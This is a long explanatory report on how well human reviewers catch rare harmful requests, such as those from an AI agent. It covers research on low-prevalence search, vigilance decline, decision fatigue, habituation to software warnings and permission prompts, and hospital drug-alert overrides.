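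Efforts to make people catch more rare targets often produce more false alarms. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this remedy also raised false alarms. In signal detection terms, people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without getting any better at telling targets from everything else.

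### Measuring detection

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30. A person who refuses 30 at random stops only about one harmful request, yet both approve 97 per cent. A principal who approves 97 per cent of an AI agent's requests could be either kind of reviewer, and a hospital's override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

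An approval rate is useful only alongside the share of requests that are harmful, and even then it shows only the most a reviewer could have caught. If 3 per cent of requests are harmful and a reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of all requests, she has refused 0.5 per cent, so she caught at most a sixth of the harmful ones and may have caught none. Her confidence is not a reliable measure either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants felt about equally confident on every task, although how well they spotted hidden defects varied a great deal between tasks.

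Waiting for real harmful requests is a slow way to measure detection. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the developer with 200 requests a day would need about four years to see 20 harmful ones. Her employer could instead plant fake harmful requests among the real ones and block them if she approved them. If she refused 15 out of 20, her detection rate would be 75 per cent, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent. If she refused 75 out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 65 to 83 per cent.

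Airports in many countries already use Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener straight away when she spots it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take extra training.

However, planting changes what it measures, because it makes harm more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T hidden among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays with planted Ts helped the students find more of the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that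 people inspected about as many items as before but looked first at those that resembled the targets they had been getting, which may explain this.

An employer who tests a developer by planting fake requests only for dangerous deletions will learn how well she catches deletions while the tests are running. The score won't show whether she would notice an agent sending a password to a stranger, and it may overstate how well she would do if the tests stopped. If the fakes have a telltale feature, such as a folder name that no real project uses, she may just learn to spot the fakes.

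### Falling vigilance

The rarity of dangerous requests affects a reviewer from her first request onwards, and time on the task may lower her detection further. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. In his best-known experiment, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Detection dropped markedly within the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes this result as the foundation of later research.

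Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at spotting rare signals over time. According to overload theories, watching for these signals is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Several findings support this. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell more when the task also required people to remember locations, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the decline seems to be worse in people who are short of sleep. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that people start to respond automatically and their minds wander. Older accounts attribute the decline to a general drop in alertness.

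If watching exhausts people, they need rest and easier judgments, but if it bores them, easier judgments could do more harm than good. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that occasional feedback on people's performance reduced the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depended on their cognitive ability. A simple depletion theory does not easily explain this, since feedback gives no rest, though a motivated person might use a dwindling resource more willingly. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still counts the cause of the decline among the field's central open questions, after more than 75 years of research on vigilance.

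Its relevance to approval requests is uncertain. Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a signal that vanished at once, so they could miss it through a moment's inattention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on, and an approval prompt also waits. The developer also has other work to do between prompts, while the volunteers only had a dial to watch. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field's first 75 years, acknowledges that many of the laboratory tasks are unrealistic. The closest match to them would be a person whose whole job is to approve requests from a queue, hour after hour.

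### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the narrower idea that making decisions is tiring and makes later decisions worse. The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The share returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy and safe answer, which in a parole hearing is to leave the prisoner in prison.

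This reading holds only if cases are heard in a more or less random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that they weren't. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they win parole less often at any hour. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible time management could produce part of the pattern. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, the cases they hear at the end of a session will mostly be refusals. Neither objection proves that tiredness had no effect, but they make it very hard to believe that tiredness alone caused a fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero.

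Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in medical records. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises two of the better-known results: doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. At a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled about 40 per cent of patients for an operation at the start of a half-day shift and about 20 per cent by the end. Outside medicine, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many.

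Almost any trend can count as fatigue if someone decides afterwards which choice was the easy one. Prescribing more drugs and recommending fewer operations both fit, for example. Patients who come in the evening may also be ill in different ways from those who come in the morning.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* to avoid both problems. It used 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on Sweden's telephone medical advice line, where a nurse rates how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The researchers published their predictions and analysis rules before getting access to the data. They expected tired nurses to rely more on the rating they usually gave for each kind of complaint, and to rate calls as more urgent overall, because sending someone to hospital is safer than asking more questions.

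In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and the phone system distributes calls between them almost at random. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, against 0.6 hours and 4 calls for the others. The two groups' ratings were nearly the same. The odds that a nurse would choose her usual rating were 7 per cent higher among the morning nurses, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the gap in urgency was a twentieth of a standard deviation. Calls just before and just after a break also differed little, and those differences were the opposite of what was predicted. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect.

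In the same records, nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to who calls at those hours and to local clinics being closed. Under the older method, it would have looked like strong evidence of decision fatigue.

They designed the study to detect an effect about half as large as the one at the orthopaedic clinic, so it could have missed a smaller one. They inferred tiredness from hours worked rather than asking the nurses, who also had software to guide them through each caller's symptoms. They could not check whether the ratings were right, so they could have missed tired nurses making more mistakes in both directions. The nurses' work was also less repetitive than the developer's. Each call brought a new caller with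 a new complaint and lasted more than seven minutes on average, while her sixtieth prompt looked exactly like the fifty-nine before it.

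## Habituation to software warnings and permission prompts

Habituation alone can stop a developer from taking in the contents of her sixtieth prompt of the day, even if she is rested and has plenty of time.

### How habituation works

Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have examined, from single-celled protozoa to people. It helps animals save energy for the stimuli that matter. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, applies a 1970 theory of habituation to computer prompts. When someone first sees a prompt, her brain forms a mental model of it. The next time, she automatically and unconsciously compares the new prompt with that model. If the two match, she responds less and relies on the model instead of looking at the prompt. Each further match strengthens the model.

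A user who has habituated to a prompt will pay attention again if it looks different enough from the one she remembers. Time away also helps because the memory fades, so the first prompt on Tuesday morning gets more attention than the last one on Monday, though usually less than the first she ever saw. Because the brain compares prompts only approximately, she will also partly ignore new prompts that resemble the familiar one.

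The match depends on how the prompt looks overall, and the developer's sixtieth prompt differed from the others only in the name of a folder.

Tiredness weakens a person's response to everything, whereas habituation weakens it only to the repeated thing and similar things. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by showing the person something completely different, because only a tired person will be slow to respond to it.

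Habituation also differs from a reasoned decision to skip a prompt. Herley describes users who ignore security advice because following it takes more effort than it is worth. These users should change their behaviour when the stakes rise, but not when a prompt turns from grey to red. Habituated people mostly respond to the change in colour and not to the higher stakes. In practice, habituation and reasoned skipping are hard to separate, because someone who has concluded that the prompts are false alarms will also stop looking at them closely.

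Habituation is also different from habit. Vance and colleagues define a habit as an automatic act that people learn because it gets them something, such as clicking "approve" to make a prompt go away. Habituation instead reduces what a developer notices, and she could have either without the other.

### Brain scans and eye tracking

People cannot reliably report their own habituation because they are not aware of it. Some researchers have therefore studied it with functional MRI, which infers brain activity from blood oxygen. In an early study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply when people saw the same images again, and that it fell more steeply for security warnings than for ordinary software screens. They concluded that people who overlook warnings are not being lazy or careless. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on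 Computers* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the abstract of a later experiment, which found a dramatic drop after only the second exposure.

These were single sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues had 15 people aged 19 to 29 come to a scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half, which the researchers call polymorphic, changed each time, gaining a warning symbol or a red background, or jiggling or growing as they appeared. A camera in the scanner tracked the participants' eyes.

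On the first day, participants' eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times in three seconds. By the fifth day, the average had dropped to 7.4. Within a day, activity in the brain's visual areas also declined with each repetition, and so did the number of pauses, by about 0.31 per repetition for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Varying the warning therefore slowed the decline in pauses by about a third but did not stop it.

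Attention partly recovered overnight. On average, participants' eyes paused 0.37 times more on a warning's first showing of the day than on its last showing the day before. Three repeats within a day reduced the number of pauses by about 0.76, so roughly half of that loss returned overnight. The eye-tracking data suggested that this recovery shrank over the week. The scans showed no clear trend, although recovery on the fifth day was too small to detect. Changing the warnings' appearance did not improve recovery.

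Fifteen people is a small sample, though an earlier pilot had led Vance and colleagues to expect a large effect. The bigger weaknesses are that participants saw 160 warnings in 15 minutes, which nobody does outside a laboratory, and that they had nothing to approve or refuse. Someone who only glances at a familiar warning may still respond to it correctly.

### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own Android phones to find out whether lower attention leads to worse decisions. They built an app store and told the students it belonged to someone else. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps from a new category. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

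The students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on this list before starting and were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. By design, at least one of the first three apps they chose each day requested a forbidden permission. The permission screen always looked the same for 55 students, while for the other 47 it switched between 16 designs, half of them animated.

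Both groups rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the students whose screen stayed the same rejected 55 per cent, and those whose screen kept changing rejected 76 per cent. The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average, about a twelfth as many as the developer gets.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging screen reduced the odds that a student would reject a risky app by only about 2.7 per cent, but students saw about 71 screens over the three weeks. Starting from odds of eight to one (89 per cent), 71 such reductions bring the odds down to about 1.2 to one (54 per cent). With the changing design, the loss per screen was less than half as large. Students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without screens, so some recovery happened here too.

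None of the risky apps did any harm, so another possible explanation is that the students may have learned that the warnings were empty and stopped caring. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, yet the group with the changing screens did much better. That is a good argument that habituation caused the 21-point gap between the groups, but it does not show that habituation caused the whole fall from 87 to 55. Some of the fall could have come from students hurrying through a chore. However, the students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the safe ones at 2.0.

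The experiment also excluded 32 students who gave up in the first week. If they were the least careful, the true figures would be lower for everyone.

### Spread to look-alike prompts

Software companies deliberately make their prompts look alike so that people know how to use them. As a result, dismissing harmless notices may lead people to ignore dangerous ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs against the clock. After each picture, they had to click "continue" to dismiss a small box reporting their score. For half of the workers, a security prompt that appeared to come from the Firefox browser replaced the first score box. For the other half, it replaced the fifteenth, after they had dismissed fourteen.

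Two of the prompts looked much like the score box. About 25 per cent of workers allowed a website's request for their location when it came first, compared with about 46 per cent after fourteen score boxes. For a request to install a browser extension, the figures were 25 and 39 per cent, a barely statistically significant difference. Two other prompts, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that could run code, looked quite different from the score box. Few people accepted either, and dismissing fourteen score boxes first did not make them more likely to.

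Some workers saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security prompt. They dismissed it about as quickly when it came fifteenth as when it came first, so they had not simply become tired or started clicking faster at everything.

The differences between the prompts are less reliable evidence. A request to save a program is out of place in a picture-sorting task, so it may have looked suspicious whatever its design. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have become absorbed in the task or better at it, which could make them quicker to dismiss anything that resembled the score box. Still, if the effect holds outside the experiment, the developer could be habituated to a deletion request she is seeing for the first time, because her agent has used the same box all day to ask about reading files.

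### Dialogs that force people to look

A changing design draws attention to the whole prompt. Other designs make people attend to the one line that matters before they can go ahead. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several of these. In some, the risky button stayed disabled for a few seconds while an animation led the eye to the key line or revealed it letter by letter. In others, people had to drag the mouse across the line or type it out.

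In their first experiment, online workers who thought they were reviewing games came to a site that seemed to need a Microsoft program. An installation box named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary box, 61 per cent of workers installed the fake program and 63 per cent installed the real one. When they had to type the publisher's name first, 32 per cent installed the fake and 60 per cent the real one. Typing the name therefore helped people tell the two apart, rather than just discouraging them from installing either.

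It did not solve the whole problem, though. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and still installed the program, 23 could later pick the name out of a list, so they had noticed it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them. They needed a better understanding of the risk, which paying attention to the publisher's name would not have given them.

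Making people wait was less useful. In a second experiment, a game requested access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With an ordinary permission box, 57 per cent allowed the cookie and 51 per cent allowed access to all the files. An animation followed by a ten-second delay reduced these figures to 24 and 19 per cent. In signal detection terms, the delay made people more reluctant to approve anything but hardly improved their ability to tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. The groups with the delay had fewer than 40 people each, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

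The third experiment tested the designs on people who had already habituated. For two and a half minutes, 872 workers answered the same box as many times as they could. "Yes" was the only answer available, and the highlighted line counted the boxes they had dismissed. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. With an ordinary box, 14 per cent pressed "No" the first time they saw the instruction, and 61 per cent never did. Yellow text on black, a format recommended for physical warning signs, had worked quite well in the first experiment, but here only 15 per cent pressed "No" the first time. With the designs that held people back, between 44 per cent and nearly three quarters did, and typing worked best.

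Everyone in this experiment had seen the box many times, so it could not measure the effect of repetition. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* with additional groups who had seen the box only a few times. With the ordinary box, more repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third. Repetition also made some of the attention-drawing designs less effective. The two designs that remained as effective both made people interact with the line itself.

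These are the most encouraging results on habituation, but the task was artificial. Pressing "No" got the workers out of a tedious job, and a more irritating box gave them more reason to look for a way out. The test also lasted only five minutes, too short to show whether people would type a name without thinking after months of practice.

The designs also take time. Workers needed a median of 37 seconds for their first box with the mouse-dragging design. With practice this dropped below five seconds, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the lasting extra delay at three to four seconds. At 200 requests a day, a four-second delay adds up to about 13 minutes, nearly half of the developer's 30 minutes for reviewing. The delay would be worthwhile only if the line she had to copy contained the fact she needed to decide. Typing a folder's name, for example, would not tell her that the folder held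 the only backup.

### Windows Vista and early Android

Microsoft had collected evidence from ordinary use before any of these experiments. Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, asked for approval whenever a program tried to change protected parts of the system. In October 2008 Microsoft reported that users approved 89 per cent of these prompts, and 91 per cent after the first major update, which reduced the number of prompts. The company worried that people were answering out of habit.

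Most Windows permission prompts followed something the user had just done, such as opening an installer, so "yes" was usually the right answer. Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7, released in 2009, which by default stopped prompting when users changed Windows settings themselves.

In 2012, Android phones showed people a list of everything an app wanted access to before they installed it, and they could accept the whole list or abandon the app. For their paper *Android Permissions*, published that year, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. Only 17 per cent of those in the laboratory looked at the permissions while installing an app, and about the same share of survey respondents said they had looked. In the laboratory group, 42 per cent did not know the lists existed.

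Even fewer people understood the permissions, with only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answering all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Drawing most users' attention to the list would therefore have achieved little. Habituation may explain why people stopped looking at a screen they had seen dozens of times, but someone who does not know what "read phone state" permits could not judge the request the first time either.

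### Browser warnings that people heeded

The evidence up to 2012 had convinced many security experts that warnings were useless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) challenged this view with records of 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings after which people continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
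|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7% | 23% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9% | 18% |
| The site cannot prove its identity (certificate error) | 33% | 70% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. In earlier laboratory studies, from about half to all participants had ignored certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt give two reasons for the difference. Browser makers had replaced small boxes with full-page warnings, partly in response to those studies, and laboratory volunteers tend to feel safe or want to finish the task. In one of the earlier studies, 46 per cent of participants gave such reasons for continuing.

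The pattern in the table also fits Herley's point about false alarms, since warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost always correct, while many certificate warnings were false. But false alarms cannot explain why Chrome users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, since both browsers were checking the same web.

Firefox remembered by default when a user had accepted a site's certificate, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox she would see two warnings and ignore one, a rate of 50 per cent. In Chrome she would see ten and ignore nine, a rate of 90 per cent, though she made the same choices. The extra warnings may also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention to each one. Chrome also did not let users continue to certain important sites,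 such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and took three clicks to get past, while Chrome's took one. The extra clicks probably had little effect on people's decisions, since 84 per cent of those who made the first two in Firefox went on to make the third, which suggests they had already decided.

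Some of the data look like habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome, in which no recognised authority vouches for the site, accounted for 56 per cent of certificate warnings, and people continued past 82 per cent of those. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and people continued past only 57 per cent of them. People were also faster with the common error, continuing past half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, against 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But this could also be a sensible response, because a certificate that expired in the past week is more surprising than one that was never valid.

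Akhawe and Felt could not tell which decisions were right, and their data came only from people who had agreed to share statistics with the browser makers. Their Firefox figure for certificate errors comes from a test version of the browser, whose users tend to be more technical.

Their findings also concern warnings that people rarely see. The 6 million Chrome warnings about harmful software appeared on 2.1 million installations, an average of fewer than three each in about five weeks. The average for certificate errors was just under four. The students in Vance and colleagues' study saw more permission screens than that on a typical day. So the studies conflict less than they seem to, since people can heed a full-page warning that appears once a fortnight and still tune out a small box that appears every few minutes.

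### What browser and phone makers changed

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, with simpler text and a prominent button for going back to safety. Its researchers reported in 2015 that nearly 30 per cent more users chose to stay safe, although they understood the danger hardly any better. Chrome also began to remember for a while when a user had accepted a site with a faulty certificate. Researchers who questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after a real warning reported in 2018 that no single reason, such as habituation, dominated people's decisions to go ahead.

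Since 2015, Android apps have had to request access to sensitive things such as the camera or location when they need them, instead of listing everything before installation. This produces more prompts, but each one concerns a single thing and appears when the user has some idea why the app needs it. Since 2020, Android has limited repeated requests by no longer showing an app's request for a permission the user has refused twice, and has withdrawn permissions from apps that people have not used for months.

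In October 2025 Google said that Chrome would begin revoking notification permission from sites whose notifications people ignored. Fewer than 1 per cent of website notifications in Chrome got any response. Each of those sites had asked for permission and received it, so many people had probably approved notifications they did not want.

In the same month Google announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users before opening a public website without an encrypted connection. To keep the prompt rare, Chrome would not repeat it for sites that a person visits regularly. In trials, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 per cent of users saw fewer than three.

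## Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe by computer answer warning prompts all day, and unlike most phone users, they have years of training in the decisions involved. Hospital systems log every answer, so researchers have been able to study millions of them. Clinicians override most alerts, but judging how many of those overrides are mistakes is much harder than counting them.

### How an alert arises

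Suppose a doctor orders spironolactone, a water tablet, for a patient who already takes candesartan for high blood pressure. The prescribing system checks the new drug against the patient's medication list and finds a rule about that pair, because together they can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. An alert interrupts the order, and the doctor can either change the order or override the alert.

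*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the alert system used by 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 active rules on drug interactions. If a combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to give up one of the drugs to continue. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the alert but had to pick a reason from a short list, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "Patient has already tolerated combination". Warnings about less serious interactions appeared without interrupting the doctor's work.

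Allergy alerts work similarly, but the system compares the new drug with the patient's recorded allergies. It usually checks for related drugs too, so a recorded morphine allergy can set off an alert for codeine.

### Why most systems warn too often

A rule about two drugs usually ignores almost everything else about the patient. A doctor ordering spironolactone will see the alert even if a blood test from that morning showed a normal potassium level.

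Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assessed alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The system listed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, even though the hospital had already switched off 12 of its 19 kinds of check. Two pharmacists independently examined the 647 alerts that the system rated severe or that concerned duplicate prescriptions. They found that 112 were wrong or lacked good evidence, such as warnings about the tiny amount of potassium in a laxative. Another 430 were correct in general but did not matter for the patient concerned. Only 105, or 16 per cent, were both correct and relevant, so a doctor who judged all 647 perfectly would have overridden about 84 per cent of them.

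Allergy alerts are also less reliable because patients' allergy lists contain errors. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found that hospital staff sometimes record ordinary side effects as allergies, and that old entries stay on file after tests have disproved them. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Opioid painkillers set off more than half of them, and nausea, a common side effect of opioids, was among the reactions most often recorded as allergic. Fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70 per cent of alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52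 per cent they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

Hospitals are nevertheless reluctant to switch alerts off. In *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, published in Australian Pharmacist, Melissa Baysari, who studies digital health at the University of Sydney, says her team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave their interaction alerts off for a study because everyone assumed the alerts worked. She also thinks that adding alerts shifts the blame from the organisation to the clinician who dismissed the one that mattered. A missing warning is easy to point to after an accident, but it is harder to notice the attention that unnecessary warnings take from many people, a few seconds at a time.

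### Override rates

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, provides the most useful comparison by type of alert. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the individual studies listed in the review. The last column covers fewer studies because not all of them checked whether the overrides were appropriate.

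| What the alert concerns | Share of alerts that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| An interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| The dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| A drug that is risky in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| A duplicate prescription | 29–96% | 82–98% |

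In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the available studies of drug interaction alerts and calculated an average override rate of 79.8 per cent.

Rates differ just as much between hospitals. The largest count, in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, covers 4,446,730 alerts at two Saudi Arabian hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95 per cent. Every 100 drug orders for inpatients set off 323 alerts. In Birmingham, prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts. The Harvard practices had pruned their rules for years, and doctors there overrode 60 per cent of 24,849 interaction alerts. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that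 64 per cent of 102,887 alerts in a Seoul emergency department were overridden. The department's system set off only about 14 alerts per 100 orders and displayed them within the order form instead of in a separate box.

These figures can't establish that clinicians override less when they get fewer alerts, because the hospitals also differ in their patients, drugs and rules. An earlier review found no relation between the number of alerts and the override rate across studies. The studies of these hospitals also count overrides differently. Yoo and colleagues used software to infer each override from the doctor's final order, so a doctor who lowered a dose for an unrelated reason would have counted as accepting the alert.

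Override rates have tended to rise. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. In another study it rose from 68.6 per cent in 2001 to 81.2 per cent in 2006, though the 2001 figure is based on only 105 alerts. Clinicians may have become less responsive, but allergy lists may also have grown longer and less accurate, which would make more of the overrides correct.

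Override rates do not always rise over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down ibuprofen-like painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4 per cent for patients who had not.

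### Overload against desensitisation

Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts as they accumulate. The term is misleading because the cause need not be tiredness. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes against each other. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort through, much of it useless. The other is desensitisation, in which they get used to a particular alert. Overload would be a reason to remove useless alerts or simplify the work, while desensitisation would be a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look.

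The study used the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They had 430,803 appointments with 99,649 patients and received two kinds of alert. The 326,203 drug alerts warned about interactions and allergies. The 1,266,325 practice reminders recommended care that was due, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

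Nobody had validated measures of overload for such records, so Ancker and colleagues devised their own. They measured the amount of work by counting each clinician's patients and appointments per year. They measured its complexity by the average number of alerts per appointment and how many kinds of illness the clinician's patients had. They could not check over a million alerts for usefulness, so they used the share that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same alert about the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26 per cent of a typical clinician's reminders and 32 per cent of the drug alerts. The researchers then compared clinicians, adjusting for differences such as profession and sex.

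The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per appointment. On that estimate, if a clinician who averages three reminders per appointment accepts 20 per cent of them, one who averages four would accept 14 per cent and one who averages five about 10 per cent. Over ten appointments, they would accept about 6.0, 5.6 and 4.9 reminders, so clinicians who received more reminders would accept fewer in total. The acceptance rate was also 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

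Clinicians with more appointments per year than the median accepted 21.8 per cent of reminders, about the same as the 20.6 per cent accepted by those with fewer. This is only weak evidence against the argument that reviewers need enough time for each request, because appointments per year are a poor measure of haste. A clinician who works two days a week may have few appointments in a year and still be rushed on both days. The records also contained no information about time pressure or interruptions.

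Clinicians whose patients had more kinds of illness accepted fewer reminders, but this result was not quite statistically significant after adjustment. Clinicians accepted nearly twice as many reminders for each additional drug alert they received per appointment, the opposite of what overload predicts. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this second result.

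The results for drug alerts were much less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them and the rate had almost no room to fall. The effect of repeats was about as large as for reminders but could have been due to chance, and the number of drug alerts per appointment had no clear effect. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 per cent and doctors 0.2 per cent. Nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, which may make the alerts more useful to them.

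To test for desensitisation, the researchers checked whether clinicians accepted new reminders readily at first and less often later. Only six new reminders had enough data. One followed the predicted pattern, but it was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results supported overload but not desensitisation.

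The case against desensitisation is weaker than the case for overload. It rests on only six reminders, and each one joined thousands that looked much like it. If habituation spreads to similar-looking prompts, as it did in Vance and colleagues' experiment with score boxes, clinicians would have half-ignored a new reminder from its first day, and there would have been no early peak. Ancker and colleagues concede that their clinicians may already have been fully desensitised. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

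Clinicians may override repeated alerts because they still agree with their first decision, rather than because of overload or desensitisation. When they overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9 per cent of its later repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4 per cent when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who carefully decides in January that a patient can safely take two drugs together will probably decide the same in June. Her log would look the same as that of a doctor who had stopped reading the alerts.

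### Whether the overrides were right

A doctor or pharmacist usually judges whether an override was right by checking the patient's records against criteria the researchers agreed on beforehand. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers judged most overrides of allergy and duplicate-prescription alerts correct. They were far more critical of overrides of alerts about kidney function and old age.

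The share of overrides judged wrong varied most for interaction alerts. The figure of 0 per cent comes from a study of overrides that intensive care clinicians had justified by calling the warning inaccurate, so it is weak evidence about interaction alerts in general. Even so, O'Sullivan and colleagues found shares ranging from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but the studies differed in their rules, alerts and sampling methods. The type of alert does not determine how often overrides are wrong, since in the Saudi hospitals reviewers most often faulted overrides of allergy alerts.

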